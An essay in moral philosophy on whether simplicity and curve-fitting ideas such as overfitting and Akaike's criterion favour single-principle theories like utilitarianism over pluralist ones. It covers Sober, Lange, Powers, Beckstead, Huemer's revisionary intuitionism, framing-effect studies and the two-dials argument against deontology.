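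Sober makes a comparable objection to Reichenbach's argument about the external world. According to Joel Velasco's (2018) review of *Ockham's Razors*, Reichenbach inferred a world outside the mind as the common cause of our experiences, and Sober replies that even if our experiences have a common cause, it might be inside our minds. The unity behind our moral judgments might also be inside our minds, and a moral realist would need a further reason to think that it reflects a unity in the moral facts.

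A different worry is that moral principles don't cause anything. A power cut stops a lamp, but the principle that one ought to produce the most good does not act on the surgeon's killing and make it right. Lange has an answer to this, since he thinks that similarities can have a common explanation that isn't a cause. In 1695, Leibniz noticed that the rule for raising a sum to a power resembles the rule for repeatedly differentiating a product. For the second power and the second derivative, the rules are:

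(*f* + *g*)² = *f*² + 2*fg* + *g*²

(*fg*)″ = *f*″*g* + 2*f*′*g*′ + *fg*″.

The coefficients are 1, 2 and 1 in both the square of a sum and the second derivative of a product, and they continue to match for higher powers and derivatives. Mathematicians later found that they match because both rules are instances of a more general theorem. This explanation doesn't involve causes, so the lack of causes in ethics doesn't prevent a single principle from explaining many duties.

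It is still odd to assign likelihoods to moral facts if the basic moral principles are necessary truths. The axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 on any hypothesis, so such truths can't favour one hypothesis over another. Lange suggests that the facts in question may not be narrowly logical truths, and he notes that Sober is willing to treat even "13 is prime" as if it were an observation. Moral philosophers can similarly take people's judgments as the evidence, since it is not a necessary truth that people make them, but they then have to explain how the judgments are connected to the facts.

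### Sober's doubts about philosophy

Sober argues in *Let's razor Ockham's razor* (1990) that parsimony makes a theory more plausible only when it reflects a difference in likelihood or prior plausibility, and that facts about the particular subject determine when it does. One of his examples comes from the biologist George Williams, who thought it unparsimonious to posit a special adaptation to explain why flying fish fall back into the sea, because their weight is enough to explain it. Sober agrees that there is no such adaptation but thinks parsimony is irrelevant. Natural selection could have made the fish heavier than air only if some of their ancestors had been lighter than air, and presumably none were.

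By this standard, a utilitarian who wants to drop the separate duty of gratitude should look for evidence comparable to the fact about the ancestors. An example might be evidence that people stop feeling bound to repay kindness when they are sure that repayment would do no good. That would be a reason to doubt the separate duty, and appealing to parsimony would not strengthen that reason.

In *Parsimony in philosophy*, Sober (2015) considers the view that philosophers should evaluate their theories by the criteria of natural science. He warns that trivial similarities between philosophy and science make this view superficially plausible. According to Lange, Sober finds many philosophical appeals to parsimony that aren't as well justified as the good ones in science, and relatively few that are. He allows that philosophers might have a justification unknown to scientists, but admits he is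 sceptical when they rely on one. According to Velasco, one argument that passes Sober's test is that the evil in the world is more likely if there is no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Like Zhao's argument, that one is about likelihoods, so Sober's general doubts don't rule Zhao's out, but they do mean that Zhao needs to defend the probabilities.

Velasco thinks Sober is too strict about entities that explain nothing. If someone made up creatures that fear people and hide perfectly, we could reasonably believe they don't exist, even though we would expect to see no trace of them whether or not they existed. He distinguishes this refusal to posit superfluous things from a general preference for fewer things. In ethics, the refusal would rule out a duty that accounts for none of our judgments. Ross's duty to keep promises accounts for our judgment that one shouldn't break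 a promise to gain a single unit of good, so a utilitarian can't call it superfluous without first explaining or discrediting that judgment.

### Lange's defence, applied to ethics

Lange defends simplicity against both Sober and Huemer. His defence concerns attempts to state the norms of a practice, such as those for when someone counts as knowing something. A good statement of these norms explains what made earlier judgments correct and determines how to judge new cases. Lange compares two disputes to show when likelihoods strongly favour a simple account of a practice.

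The first is about beliefs that can end a series of demands for justification, such as "All bachelors are unmarried" and "There have been black dogs". On the traditional view, the belief about bachelors gets this status from the meanings of words and the belief about dogs gets it from the evidence. W. V. Quine thought that both get it by being so central to our other beliefs that we could hardly give them up. It would be a coincidence if two unrelated sources gave beliefs exactly the same special status, so Lange thinks that simplicity counts substantially in favour of Quine's account.

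The second dispute is about whether all scientific explanations explain in the same way. Lange thinks simplicity counts for less here, for two reasons. The power to explain is not very specific, so it would be less of a coincidence if several different things had it. There are also many apparently different kinds of explanation, which would be less likely if their power to explain came from a single source.

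By these criteria, Ross's duties look more like the second case. Wrongness is not a very specific property, and it would not be surprising if an act could be wrong for several unrelated reasons. The duties also seem quite varied, from making up for past wrongs to improving oneself. Lange doesn't discuss this example, but his reasoning suggests that simplicity should count a little in favour of a single moral principle.

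The case for a single principle would be stronger if duties had a more specific similarity, comparable to a shared misspelling. Consent may provide one. Taking someone's property, reading their diary and breaking a promise to them usually stop being wrong if that person freely agrees. It would be surprising for the same condition to cancel all these duties if they were unrelated. But the similarity is poor evidence for utilitarianism, since people can freely agree to things that reduce total pleasure. It fits Kant's humanity formula better, but has little to do with the duty to improve oneself.

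As an example involving morality, Lange mentions David Enoch and Levi Spectre, who compare accounts of moral and legal reasoning and count it as an advantage if one unifies phenomena that seem unified. But a realist may want to know what is right regardless of our practice, which is closer to the questions about what exists that Lange sets aside. He suggests that simplicity may matter for those questions too. If it didn't, our best account of what exists would often conflict with our best account of our practices, and we would have to reform practices that otherwise seem uncontroversial and successful.

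That consideration may carry some weight in science, where scientists generally agree that their practices succeed. It carries less in ethics, where many philosophers think common morality needs reform. A simple principle might perfectly summarize the moral practice of a society that accepted slavery, but its simplicity would be no reason to think it true.

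## Moral theories that follow intuitions too closely

Scientists are also wary of complicated theories because measurements contain errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the errors along with the facts. Statisticians call this overfitting. Some moral intuitions are presumably wrong too, so a theory that agrees with all of them may be worse than one that disagrees with a few.

### Fitting curves to noisy points

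Suppose *y* is always twice *x*, and someone who doesn't know this measures *y* when *x* is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. By chance, her instrument alternates between reading one unit too high and one unit too low, so she records 3, 3, 7, 7 and 11. She wants to predict *y* when *x* is 6, where the true value is 12.

The straight line that best fits her readings predicts 12.2. A curve that includes powers of *x* up to the fourth has five adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all five points, but it predicts 43. Its bends follow the errors in the readings, and beyond the last reading they take it far from the truth. She could also make the opposite mistake, called underfitting, by using a horizontal line. The best horizontal line predicts 6.2 because it doesn't account for the rise in the readings.

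Many philosophers thought that data could not show what kind of curve to draw, and that simplicity or prior probabilities had to settle the question. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, drew their attention to a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. Akaike showed how to use the data to estimate how well each kind of curve will predict new data:

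estimated predictive accuracy = log *L* − *k*.

*L* is the likelihood of the best-fitting curve of that kind, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. In large samples, an unnecessary parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on average, by fitting noise, and makes predictions of new data worse by about the same amount. The penalty for each parameter is one unit because it has to cover both effects.

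Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve and have a typical size of one unit. The sloping line then scores −4.4, the five-parameter curve −5 and the horizontal line −23.4, leaving out a constant that is the same for all three.

### Twelve verdicts

To apply this to ethics, suppose we have verdicts on twelve cases and a principle that matches nine of them. If we treat the other three as mistakes, the best estimate of the error rate is 3/12. The likelihood is then 0.75⁹ × 0.25³, and its natural logarithm is −6.7. The error rate is an adjustable parameter, so we subtract 1, which gives the principle a score of −7.7.

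We could instead add exceptions until the theory matches all twelve verdicts. This might take more than three, because an exception that corrects one verdict can make another wrong, which then requires a further exception. A perfect fit has a log-likelihood of 0, so the theory loses points only for its adjustable parts.

The table also gives scores on two other criteria. One is the Bayesian Information Criterion, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which subtracts (log *n*)/2 for each parameter, where *n* is the number of data points. With twelve verdicts, that is 1.24 per parameter. The last column gives the Akaike score with a common correction for small samples, which subtracts a further *k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1).

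| Theory | Log-likelihood | Adjustable parts | Akaike | Bayesian | Akaike, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, three misses | −6.7 | 1 | −7.7 | −8.0 | −7.9 |
| Perfect fit, five exceptions | 0 | 6 | −6 | −7.5 | −14.4 |
| Perfect fit, eight exceptions | 0 | 9 | −9 | −11.2 | −54 |

By Akaike's criterion, adding five exceptions to save three verdicts is worthwhile, but adding eight is not. With the small-sample correction, even five is far too many. Forster suggests that Akaike's criterion and the Bayesian one may serve different purposes, the first for making accurate predictions and the second for finding what is probably true. If so, a moral philosopher who wants to know which theory is true has reason to use the Bayesian scores, which narrowly favour the five exceptions.

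This is a toy example with only twelve verdicts, and it treats exceptions as if they were numerical parameters. An unnecessary parameter usually improves the fit only slightly, but a philosopher can write an exception that is certain to remove a particular conflict. If three exceptions were enough to repair the three verdicts, the theory would score −4 on Akaike's criterion, much better than the plain principle, however arbitrary the exceptions were. A penalty of one unit per exception is therefore probably too low.

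A philosopher could also avoid the charge by presenting the principle and its exceptions as a single fixed theory with nothing to adjust. Forster and Sober recognized a similar problem in fitting curves. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* traces it to violating a general maxim that trading fit against simplicity gives good results only when we have some reason, apart from the current data, to consider the models we compare. By that standard, an exception for promises to the dead is legitimate if someone had a reason to propose it before noticing that the principle gave the wrong answer about a grave.

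### Intuitions as data

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compared reflective equilibrium to fitting a curve before anyone had applied the term "overfitting" to ethics at length. The data are a person's intuitions about particular cases, and the curves are sets of moral principles. To choose a curve, the person also needs a view of how her intuitions go wrong, and prior probabilities that reflect all her other reasons for favouring a principle. Two people with the same intuitions can therefore reach different equilibria if one expects larger errors. Hanson thinks that the larger the errors a person expects, the more she should prefer simple principles, because large errors make it hard to tell whether a bump in the data reflects a real bend in the curve.

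Hanson, whose own concern was health care, argued that our intuitions about it are especially unreliable because they evolved partly to signal loyalty to allies. He proposed giving them less weight and extending principles from areas where our intuitions are better. The same method works for the measurements above. If the experimenter learned that her readings at 3 and 4 were worthless, she could fit a line to the other three and get values of 6.4 and 8.5 at those points, close to the true values of 6 and 8. Similarly, someone who distrusted her intuitions about medicine could look for principles that fit her judgments about food, housing and work, then apply them to medicine. Hanson says that distrusting a broad set of intuitions might lead us to a very simple principle such as utilitarianism, but need not.

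Beckstead (2013), who credits Hanson with the comparison, takes it literally. He regards intuitions as data and thinks we should update our confidence in moral theories by the usual rules for imperfect evidence. He uses an example from mathematics to answer the objection that ethics is a priori and needs different rules. In the example, people can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but they have fallible tests for both properties. If they seem to find a few functions that are differentiable but not continuous, how seriously they should take these counterexamples depends on how often the tests fail.

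Beckstead infers that a few counterexamples are weak evidence against a moral theory that otherwise does well. Suppose a theory contradicts an intuition that comes from a source that is right 60% of the time. On its own, the intuition would limit the theory's probability to 40%. But if the theory fits many other intuitions and has no equally good rival, that success is evidence that the intuition is mistaken. He has seen philosophers reject hedonism mainly because of one thought experiment, Robert Nozick's machine that gives people any experiences they want. He compares this to rejecting a curve because it misses a few data points.

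Beckstead does allow that a single kind of counterexample can be enough to reject a theory. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing. Derek Parfit described one hell in which some people suffer greatly, and another with the same people plus many more who suffer slightly less. The second has the higher average, so average utilitarianism absurdly implies that it is better. Beckstead thinks a counterexample is especially powerful if it reveals an implication that the people who devised the theory didn't intend, differs from the cases they considered, and concerns something people have firm opinions about.

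The transplant case meets the last condition, but modern utilitarians have long known about it. Familiarity doesn't make the case weaker evidence, but they should already have taken it into account, so hearing it again should not change their minds.

The argument also favours simple theories only if our prior probabilities do, since expecting more error in the data means we should rely more on those priors. Beckstead accordingly says only that someone who already values simplicity, and who is torn between rule consequentialism and a pluralist theory with more adjustable parts, might move towards rule consequentialism. He doesn't try to show that people ought to value simplicity.

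### Powers on moral models

Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral philosophers have no established practice for avoiding overfitting. She distinguishes moral laws from moral models. A moral law is true without exception and, on the usual view, helps to make particular acts right or wrong. A moral model only predicts which acts are right or wrong. It can be useful even if it oversimplifies or contradicts another useful model.

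Biologists have a model of the cell membrane that predicts what can pass through it, although they may have no law about membranes that has no exceptions. Similarly, a utilitarian might think that the right act is the one that actually turns out best, and use "do what you expect to turn out best" as a model. She would usually get the right answer from it, but she wouldn't think that her expectations made the act right.

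Powers treats the data as pairs, each with a description of a case and the verdict we hope a model will give. Her main example of overfitting to such pairs concerns Kant. His humanity formula applies to all persons, without distinguishing between men and women. But Kant also accepted the husband's superiority to the wife, and tried to reconcile this with the equality of the partners. Powers suggests that we can think of the husband's superiority as an extra parameter that makes the formula fit what people around Kant thought about marriage. She doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way.

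She finds four faults in overfitted models:

- Their builders make unprincipled additions, and then give the models too much credit for fitting the data.
- They can fit almost anything, so they suggest connections that don't exist.
- They predict badly. A model that includes the husband's superiority would also approve of unequal incomes and of inequality in public life.
- They don't help us find bad data, because they accommodate false verdicts as readily as true ones. A more rigid model would have conflicted with the common view of marriage, and the conflict could have been a reason to question that view.

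The last fault seems to me the most important, but Kant's case also shows the limits of diagnosing a theory as overfitted. Someone who adds "and never kill one person to save others" to a utilitarian principle also complicates it to save a verdict that nearly everyone accepts. Powers says that accommodating the transplant verdict doesn't seem suspect, whereas accommodating some other verdicts does. Added complexity can't explain the difference, because both additions complicate a simple principle. We object to Kant's addition because we think the verdict behind it is false. Overfitting is at most a warning sign, as Powers acknowledges when she says that the best way to diagnose the problem is to point out that gender inequality is wrong.

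### Which cases to fit

Powers thinks philosophers still run this risk, most visibly in work on the trolley problem. When a principle has an unwelcome implication for a new case, they revise the principle and then invent another case. The index of a 2022 book by Kamm lists 25 cases under the trolley problem, many with variations. Powers sees the same pattern in work on self-defence and moral responsibility. Every revision may have been correct, but she considers this optimistic.

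Scientists often guard against overfitting by building a model with some of their data and testing it on the rest. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, because it is unclear which verdicts to set aside and whether we have enough good ones to spare. Another difficulty is that moral philosophers already know the famous cases and can hardly forget them while building a theory.

Powers would prefer simpler models only to break ties. A more complex model might explain more or cover more cases, and in ethics it is hard to tell how much these advantages matter. She therefore gives simplicity much less weight than Akaike's criterion does, which favors a worse-fitting model if it has sufficiently fewer parameters. Her view doesn't support a systematizer who wants simplicity to overrule the transplant verdict. She also doesn't think we should trust whatever most models agree on, because the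 disputed cases are the ones we need help with.

She proposes being more selective about which cases we fit our theories to, giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of evaluation. We can't fit only the correct verdicts, because we don't know which ones those are. Her model is a family of examples in the theory of knowledge, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Her students can invent good new ones within five minutes, which suggests that the examples have something definite in common.

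The original trolley case and the one in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge both come from a simple rule for describing a choice between harming one person and letting many die. Powers is less sure about two of Kamm's cases, in which a tractor is also heading towards the five. In one, turning the trolley kills a person whose body stops the tractor. In the other, the person still dies, but the turning trolley presses a switch that stops the tractor. Someone looking for exceptionless moral laws would have to account for both cases, while someone building a model might reasonably decide that they fall outside its scope.

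The rule doesn't clearly exclude the tractor cases, though, because both require us to choose between harming one person and letting five die. Whether they count as unusual depends on how much detail we include in the rule, and Powers offers no test for when a rule is too complicated. The surgeon's choice fits the simple rule as well as the footbridge does. Under Powers's advice, we would therefore still count the transplant verdict as data, and would mainly avoid building theories around much stranger cases.

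### Noise and bias

So far, the errors in the experimenter's readings have cancelled out. Suppose instead that her instrument also adds two units to every reading. The best straight line now predicts 14.2, while the true value is still 12. The line is still far more accurate than the curve with five parameters, which predicts 45, but its simplicity doesn't remove the extra two units. All three curves also have the same Akaike scores as before, because each can shift upwards by two units and fit the new readings just as well, so the criterion can't detect an error that affects every reading equally.

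Beckstead illustrates the same difference with two compasses. The first is often wrong, but it is as likely to point too far east as too far west, so averaging many readings will reveal north. The second varies around a single reading taken from the first, so averaging its readings will reveal only the direction of that one reading.

The common view in Kant's time that wives should obey their husbands was a systematic error, so surveying more people would not have averaged it out. A simple theory can also fit such mistaken verdicts well. The principle "Everyone should obey their natural superiors" would have matched what many people then thought about wives, servants and subjects, without exceptions. An eighteenth-century philosopher who worried about overfitting might have preferred it to Kant's humanity formula with an awkward addition about husbands.

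Noise also seems a poor explanation of the transplant verdict, because almost everyone reaches it and holds it firmly. Judgments about cases involving tractors and switches are more likely to waver, and a theory that follows them closely may well be fitting noise. If the transplant verdict is mistaken, the cause is probably a bias that most people share. Beckstead advises relying more on prior probabilities when errors are of that kind, so it matters whether simple moral theories should get higher priors.

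Someone who ignores the intuitive verdict may also be underfitting. When a curve misses several points, scientists look for a pattern in the misses. Scattered misses are likely to be noise, but if the points in one region all lie on the same side of the curve, the curve probably has the wrong shape. Act utilitarianism's conflicts with intuition form a pattern, since many of them involve harming someone as a means or betraying someone's trust. A pluralist will conclude that the theory is missing a duty. But a shared bias would also produce a pattern, so the utilitarian can explain it as a region of bad data like the one Hanson saw in health care.

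A weather forecaster can test a model by comparing its predictions with the weather. Powers admits that we have no such check in ethics, and that it may be unclear whether we can ever know that a model's predictions match the moral facts. She sets the question aside because a model could predict accurately even if we couldn't confirm it. That is true, but much of the scientific case for avoiding overfitting rests on such checks, which have repeatedly shown that overfitted models fail on new data.

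In ethics, the only new data for testing a theory are more verdicts. If a theory correctly predicted verdicts we had set aside, we would have evidence that it captures how people judge, which is what psychologists want when they model moral choices. But a theory that included the husband's superiority over his wife would easily have passed this test on the verdicts of Kant's neighbours. To learn whether a widely shared verdict is a bias or a moral truth, we would need evidence about what produces it.

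## Revisionary intuitionism: which intuitions to discount

Huemer thinks we already know a good deal about what produces moral intuitions, and that this knowledge should change which ones philosophers rely on. Ross and most other intuitionists reached views close to common morality. Huemer agrees with them that moral knowledge rests on intuition, but he thinks an intuitionist should probably reject a wide range of common moral beliefs. He calls this position revisionary intuitionism.

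### Huemer's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All justification for moral beliefs comes ultimately from intuitions.
2. Culture, evolution, emotion and self-interest distort some moral intuitions, each in a direction we can identify.
3. These distortions mostly affect intuitions about particular cases, and about rules of middling generality such as "adultery is wrong".
4. They affect intuitions about very general principles less, but people often accept a generalization after thinking only of typical cases.
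5. Formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without calling anything good or bad, largely escape both problems.
6. So we should give the most weight to the intuitions that are least likely to be distorted, even if this means revising common morality a great deal.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Most people in Western societies find polygamy clearly wrong, but a catalogue that Huemer cites lists 1,045 societies with at least occasional polygamy and only 186 without it. A verdict on polygamy is poor evidence if it depends mainly on where someone was born. People also have a self-interested motive to think that animals don't matter much, since they might otherwise have to give up their favourite foods. Strong feelings can distort a judgment even when the person making it has nothing at stake, which is why a court would not let a rape victim serve on the jury in someone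 else's rape trial.

Evolution is a harder case, because we trust eyesight even though it evolved. Huemer answers that an animal trying to avoid predators does better with true beliefs about where they are, so natural selection favours accurate perception. But values determine what an animal tries to do, and selection favours goals that lead to more offspring, whether or not those goals are good. For example, the belief that we owe far more to our own children than to strangers would have spread even if it were false.

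Suppose a woman feels that incest between consenting adults is wrong, then learns that evolution would have given her this feeling whether or not it is wrong. Huemer thinks she now has a reason to stop relying on the feeling, but no reason to think that incest is permissible. Similarly, an explanation that discredits our intuition about the transplant case would not show that the surgeon may kill his patient. We would still need a positive reason to think so, such as the intuition that one ought to produce the most good, and that intuition would have to pass the same test.

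Huemer turns these points into four rules:

- Rely on large groups of intuitions that fit together, and not on any single one.
- Avoid intuitions that few people share, that belong to your own culture, or that flatter it.
- Distrust intuitions in favour of behaviour that would have helped our ancestors reproduce, especially if they fit badly with other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favour you over others.

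Conventional sexual morality does badly by these rules. People have strong feelings about it, their attitudes vary across cultures, and evolution explains many of the attitudes that don't vary. Huemer would keep only the parts that follow from general principles of benevolence and respect. He rejects the specific prohibitions because of where they came from, and the simpler morality that results is a side effect.

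The transplant verdict does much better. Nearly everyone who hears the case shares it, and it fits with many other verdicts about using people. Self-interest, if anything, should favour the killing, because someone who didn't know which of the six people she would be would have five chances in six of benefiting, though healthy readers may identify with the healthy man. The rule about evolution is more of a threat, since a horror of killing members of one's own group probably did help our ancestors, but a wish to save their lives presumably helped too. Huemer does not treat the verdict as discredited. In a later summary of his view, he says he feels sympathetic to the case for utilitarianism on some days, until he remembers the organ-harvesting doctor.

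### Distance, conspicuousness and gravity

Singer blamed physical distance for people's lenient judgments about giving to charity. Peter Unger, in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), put more emphasis on how conspicuous the suffering is. Both concluded that people must give much more, and their argument still applies to people who already give a lot. Suppose you have given away most of your income when you walk past a drowning child. You would still have to save her, even if it ruined your clothes. If a starving child abroad has an equal claim on you, you also have to give more to charity, and you can repeat this reasoning until you have very little left. Huemer points out that a sceptic might find this conclusion no more plausible than the claim that conspicuousness matters.

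Unger also thought that people's reactions to trolley-like cases follow rules that look silly once stated. People find it easier to justify changing a moving object's direction than its speed, and moving an object into a person than a person into an object. They also mind less if gravity causes the movement than if somebody applies a force. Such rules might explain why people accept steering a trolley towards one person but not pushing a man off a footbridge into its path.

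An experiment in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* happens to bear on the rule about gravity. Participants rated ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating was 5.3 for pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, 4.5 for pulling a lever to drop someone through a trapdoor into its path, and 3.7 for switching the boxcar onto a sidetrack with one person on it.

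The trapdoor removes physical contact and also replaces a push with gravity, so the experiment doesn't isolate Unger's rule. But neither feature seems to matter much morally, and together they account for about half of the gap between pushing and switching, so they exaggerate the distinction between the two cases. The other half remains when the victim falls through a trapdoor. A deontologist would say it reflects the difference between killing someone as a means and as a side effect.

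### Experiments on order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman mainly wanted to know whether expertise protects people from irrelevant influences. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they had already found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. Their later study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the sidetrack case and one of the other two boxcar cases, in random order. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider how they would respond to other versions of the case.

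Participants who read the sidetrack case first gave it an average of 3.2, and those who read it second gave it 4.2. This is a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider medium-sized. Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else, and the enforced delay didn't help. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases as equally bad when the sidetrack came first, and 56% did so when it came second. (There were only 99 of them, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution about the subgroups.)

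Wording had an even larger effect. Participants also chose between two programmes for responding to a disaster. In one version, they could save 200 of 800 people for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people saved, and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were worded in terms of deaths. Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

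These figures don't directly measure how many people would have changed their minds. Demaree-Cotton (2014) proposes a way to estimate this in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* In one study, participants rated a man's lie about a defect in a car he was selling, once with a stranger as the buyer and once with a friend. When the stranger case came first, 88% thought lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66% when the friend case came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined 22% of the judgments and made no difference to the other 78%. She thinks effects of this size are too small to show that moral intuitions in general are unreliable.

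The 22% is a minimum, however, because some people might have changed their minds in the opposite direction, and their changes would cancel out in the totals. The same percentages are compatible with as many as 46% of people changing their answers. For this sort of reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers can't measure the extent of these effects without showing both versions to the same people.

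If the minimum, 22% of people, would give different answers in the two orders, at least one of each person's two answers must be wrong, so at least 11% of all the answers are wrong. That is close to the error rate of 0.1 in the earlier comparison, where a single principle that conflicted with two judgments out of ten did worse than pluralism. Errors of this size would therefore not be enough to defend a simple theory that conflicts with many judgments.

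*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is the largest review. It pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive wording, such as "lives saved", with negative wording, such as "lives lost". In experiments that showed each person only one version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Journals tend to publish striking results, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of people approve of an option under one wording, 69% would approve under the other with an effect of 0.50, and 59% with an effect of 0.22.

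McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggested. They criticize her for treating the difference between two groups as the chance that a frame determined a given person's judgment. But their corrected estimate is much smaller than the effects that made these experiments famous. They add that how much unreliability we should tolerate depends on what is at stake. In an earlier exchange, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) argued that framing would be a problem even if it changed only a minority of judgments. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that wording can also change how strongly an intuition strikes people without reversing it. This matters when a philosopher decides whether an intuition is firm enough to outweigh a simple theory.

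The experiments cast more doubt on some verdicts than on others. Changing the order of the boxcar cases shifted the average rating for switching by a full point, but shifted the rating for pushing only from 5.5 to 5.2. The transplant is more like pushing, since the surgeon also uses someone's body as a means. So the intuition against the transplant, which gives act consequentialists the most trouble, seems to be one of the more stable ones. Act consequentialists agree with the less stable verdict, that it is permissible to divert a runaway vehicle towards one person.

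Revulsion also doesn't look like a good general explanation of moral judgments. In *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 50 studies in which participants judged a case while something unrelated to it, such as a bad smell, disgusted them. Disgust made their judgments harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations, and the effect disappeared after a correction for publication bias. But the surgeon's act is disgusting in itself, and these studies don't measure how much that disgust contributes to the verdict.

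The experiments also may not have measured intuitions in Huemer's sense. Chudárková (2020), in *Kritika intuicionismu a Huemerův pokus o jeho revizi*, notes that psychologists use the word for quick, automatic and often emotional judgments, whereas philosophers usually mean something that survives reflection. But reflection did not make the effects smaller, so this difference does not seem to protect philosophical intuitions from the findings. Chudárková concludes that intuitionism remains problematic even after Huemer's revisions.

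Huemer's ranking implies that general principles should be more stable than verdicts about cases, and the evidence on this is mixed. In their first study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers thought it worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. They did not reproduce this result in their second study. But they found that 32% of philosophers who had read the trapdoor case thought it morally better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing. Huemer might call both principles mid-level, and the experiments did not test formal principles.

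### Formal intuitions

Huemer's usual example of a formal intuition is that "better than" is transitive: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Another is that two things alike in every other respect must also be alike morally. Such principles don't imply that anything in particular is good or bad, so culture and self-interest give people little reason to accept them.

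They are still generalizations, and Huemer warns that generalizations often seem true only because we haven't thought of the right counterexample. One example is the seemingly obvious claim that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This fails if two assassins shoot at the same man and the first bullet kills him just before the second arrives. The first shot caused his death, but he would have died without it. Huemer thinks formal moral principles are safer because we can see why they must be true. He says that if someone proposes a counterexample to one, we call it a paradox and don't simply give up the principle.

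Huemer's own work contains an exception. His 2008 list of formal intuitions includes the principle that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, then it is wrong to do both. *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer 2009) describes a man defusing a bomb that will explode unless he cuts the red wire and the blue wire at the same time. It would be wrong to cut only the red wire and wrong to cut only the blue one, but it isn't wrong to cut both. Nobody finds this paradoxical, so the principle needs correcting. Huemer now says that doing both is wrong if doing A is wrong and doing B is wrong even for someone who is also doing A. This version may well be true, but the first one also seemed obvious.

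### The two dials

Huemer uses the corrected principle against deontology. He targets the claim that some way of harming people is wrong even if it produces a somewhat greater benefit for others. This claim is very modest, because it allows such harm to prevent a catastrophe and doesn't specify which way of harming people is wrong.

Suppose two acts, A1 and A2, affect two people. A1 gives the first person −1 and the second +2, and A2 gives the first +2 and the second −1. Each act harms one person to give the other a larger benefit, but doing both leaves each person better off by 1.

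In Huemer's story, a prison is unjustly torturing two prisoners, A and B, with electric current. Mary, who works there, can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first raises A's pain and lowers B's by twice as much, and the second does the same with the prisoners swapped. The table's pain scale fits Huemer's illustration.

| Mary's choice | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Turn neither dial | 3 | 3 |
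| Turn only the first | 4 | 1 |
| Turn only the second | 1 | 4 |
| Turn both | 2 | 2 |

If deontologists are right, turning the first dial seems wrong, because Mary would be torturing A more in order to help B. Turning the second dial afterwards also seems wrong, because she would be torturing B more in order to help A. By the corrected principle, it is then wrong to turn both. But turning both spares each man some pain and harms nobody, so it is surely permissible. Huemer concludes that even this modest form of deontology is false.

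The story is far-fetched, but *The biggest problem with deontology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a version with money. One computer program steals $1 from A and gives $2 to B, and another steals $1 from B and gives $2 to A. Running both leaves each person a dollar richer.

A deontologist might say that turning both dials is a single act, which harms nobody. Huemer replies that whether Mary's behaviour is permissible can't depend on how we count her acts. He compares this to Galileo's argument against Aristotle, who thought that heavier objects fall faster. On Aristotle's view, a musket ball tied to a cannonball should fall faster than the cannonball alone if we count the pair as one object, but slower if we count it as two, because the lighter ball should hold the heavier one back.

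Another answer is that each man would consent to his own extra pain on condition that Mary also turns the other dial. But each might consent only to the option that is best for him. Mary would then have to leave both dials alone, although both men would prefer her to turn both. The deontologist could also say that turning the second dial doesn't harm B, since he still ends up with less pain than he started with. Huemer replies with the case of a torturer whose machine is failing. When she turns it up, her victim's pain keeps falling, but she harms him by making it fall more slowly. Nor can turning the second dial be justified as compensation for A, since a thief who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to compensate the first.

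The most promising answer is to exempt harms that are part of a set of acts that together benefit everyone affected. Huemer calls this exemption ad hoc and thinks it gives too much importance to Mary's past. Suppose she finds A's pain at 4 and B's at 1, and can't remember whether she or another guard turned the first dial. It would be odd if she had to find out before she was allowed to turn the second. Or suppose she turned the first dial ten years ago, and now finds the same two men in the same situation in another prison. Turning only the second dial now seems wrong, and Huemer sees no reason why waiting one second instead of ten years should make it right.

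These are real drawbacks, but the exemption is less arbitrary than Huemer suggests. A deontologist could hold that harming someone for other people's benefit is wrong because it leaves him worse off than leaving him alone would have. Neither prisoner could make that complaint against someone who turns both dials. On Scanlon's theory, it is hard to see how either man could reasonably reject a principle that allows turning both. Someone could have proposed this reason before hearing about the dials, so the exemption isn't just a way to preserve a verdict about them. A rule with this exemption also still forbids the surgeon from killing his patient, because the patient gets nothing in return.

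Huemer admits that he can't make the killing seem much less wrong, and says that every theory may have strongly counterintuitive results. Consequentialists can take the dials case as a reason to doubt deontology, but deontologists can apparently keep their theory by adding one more exception and accepting some awkwardness about memory and time.

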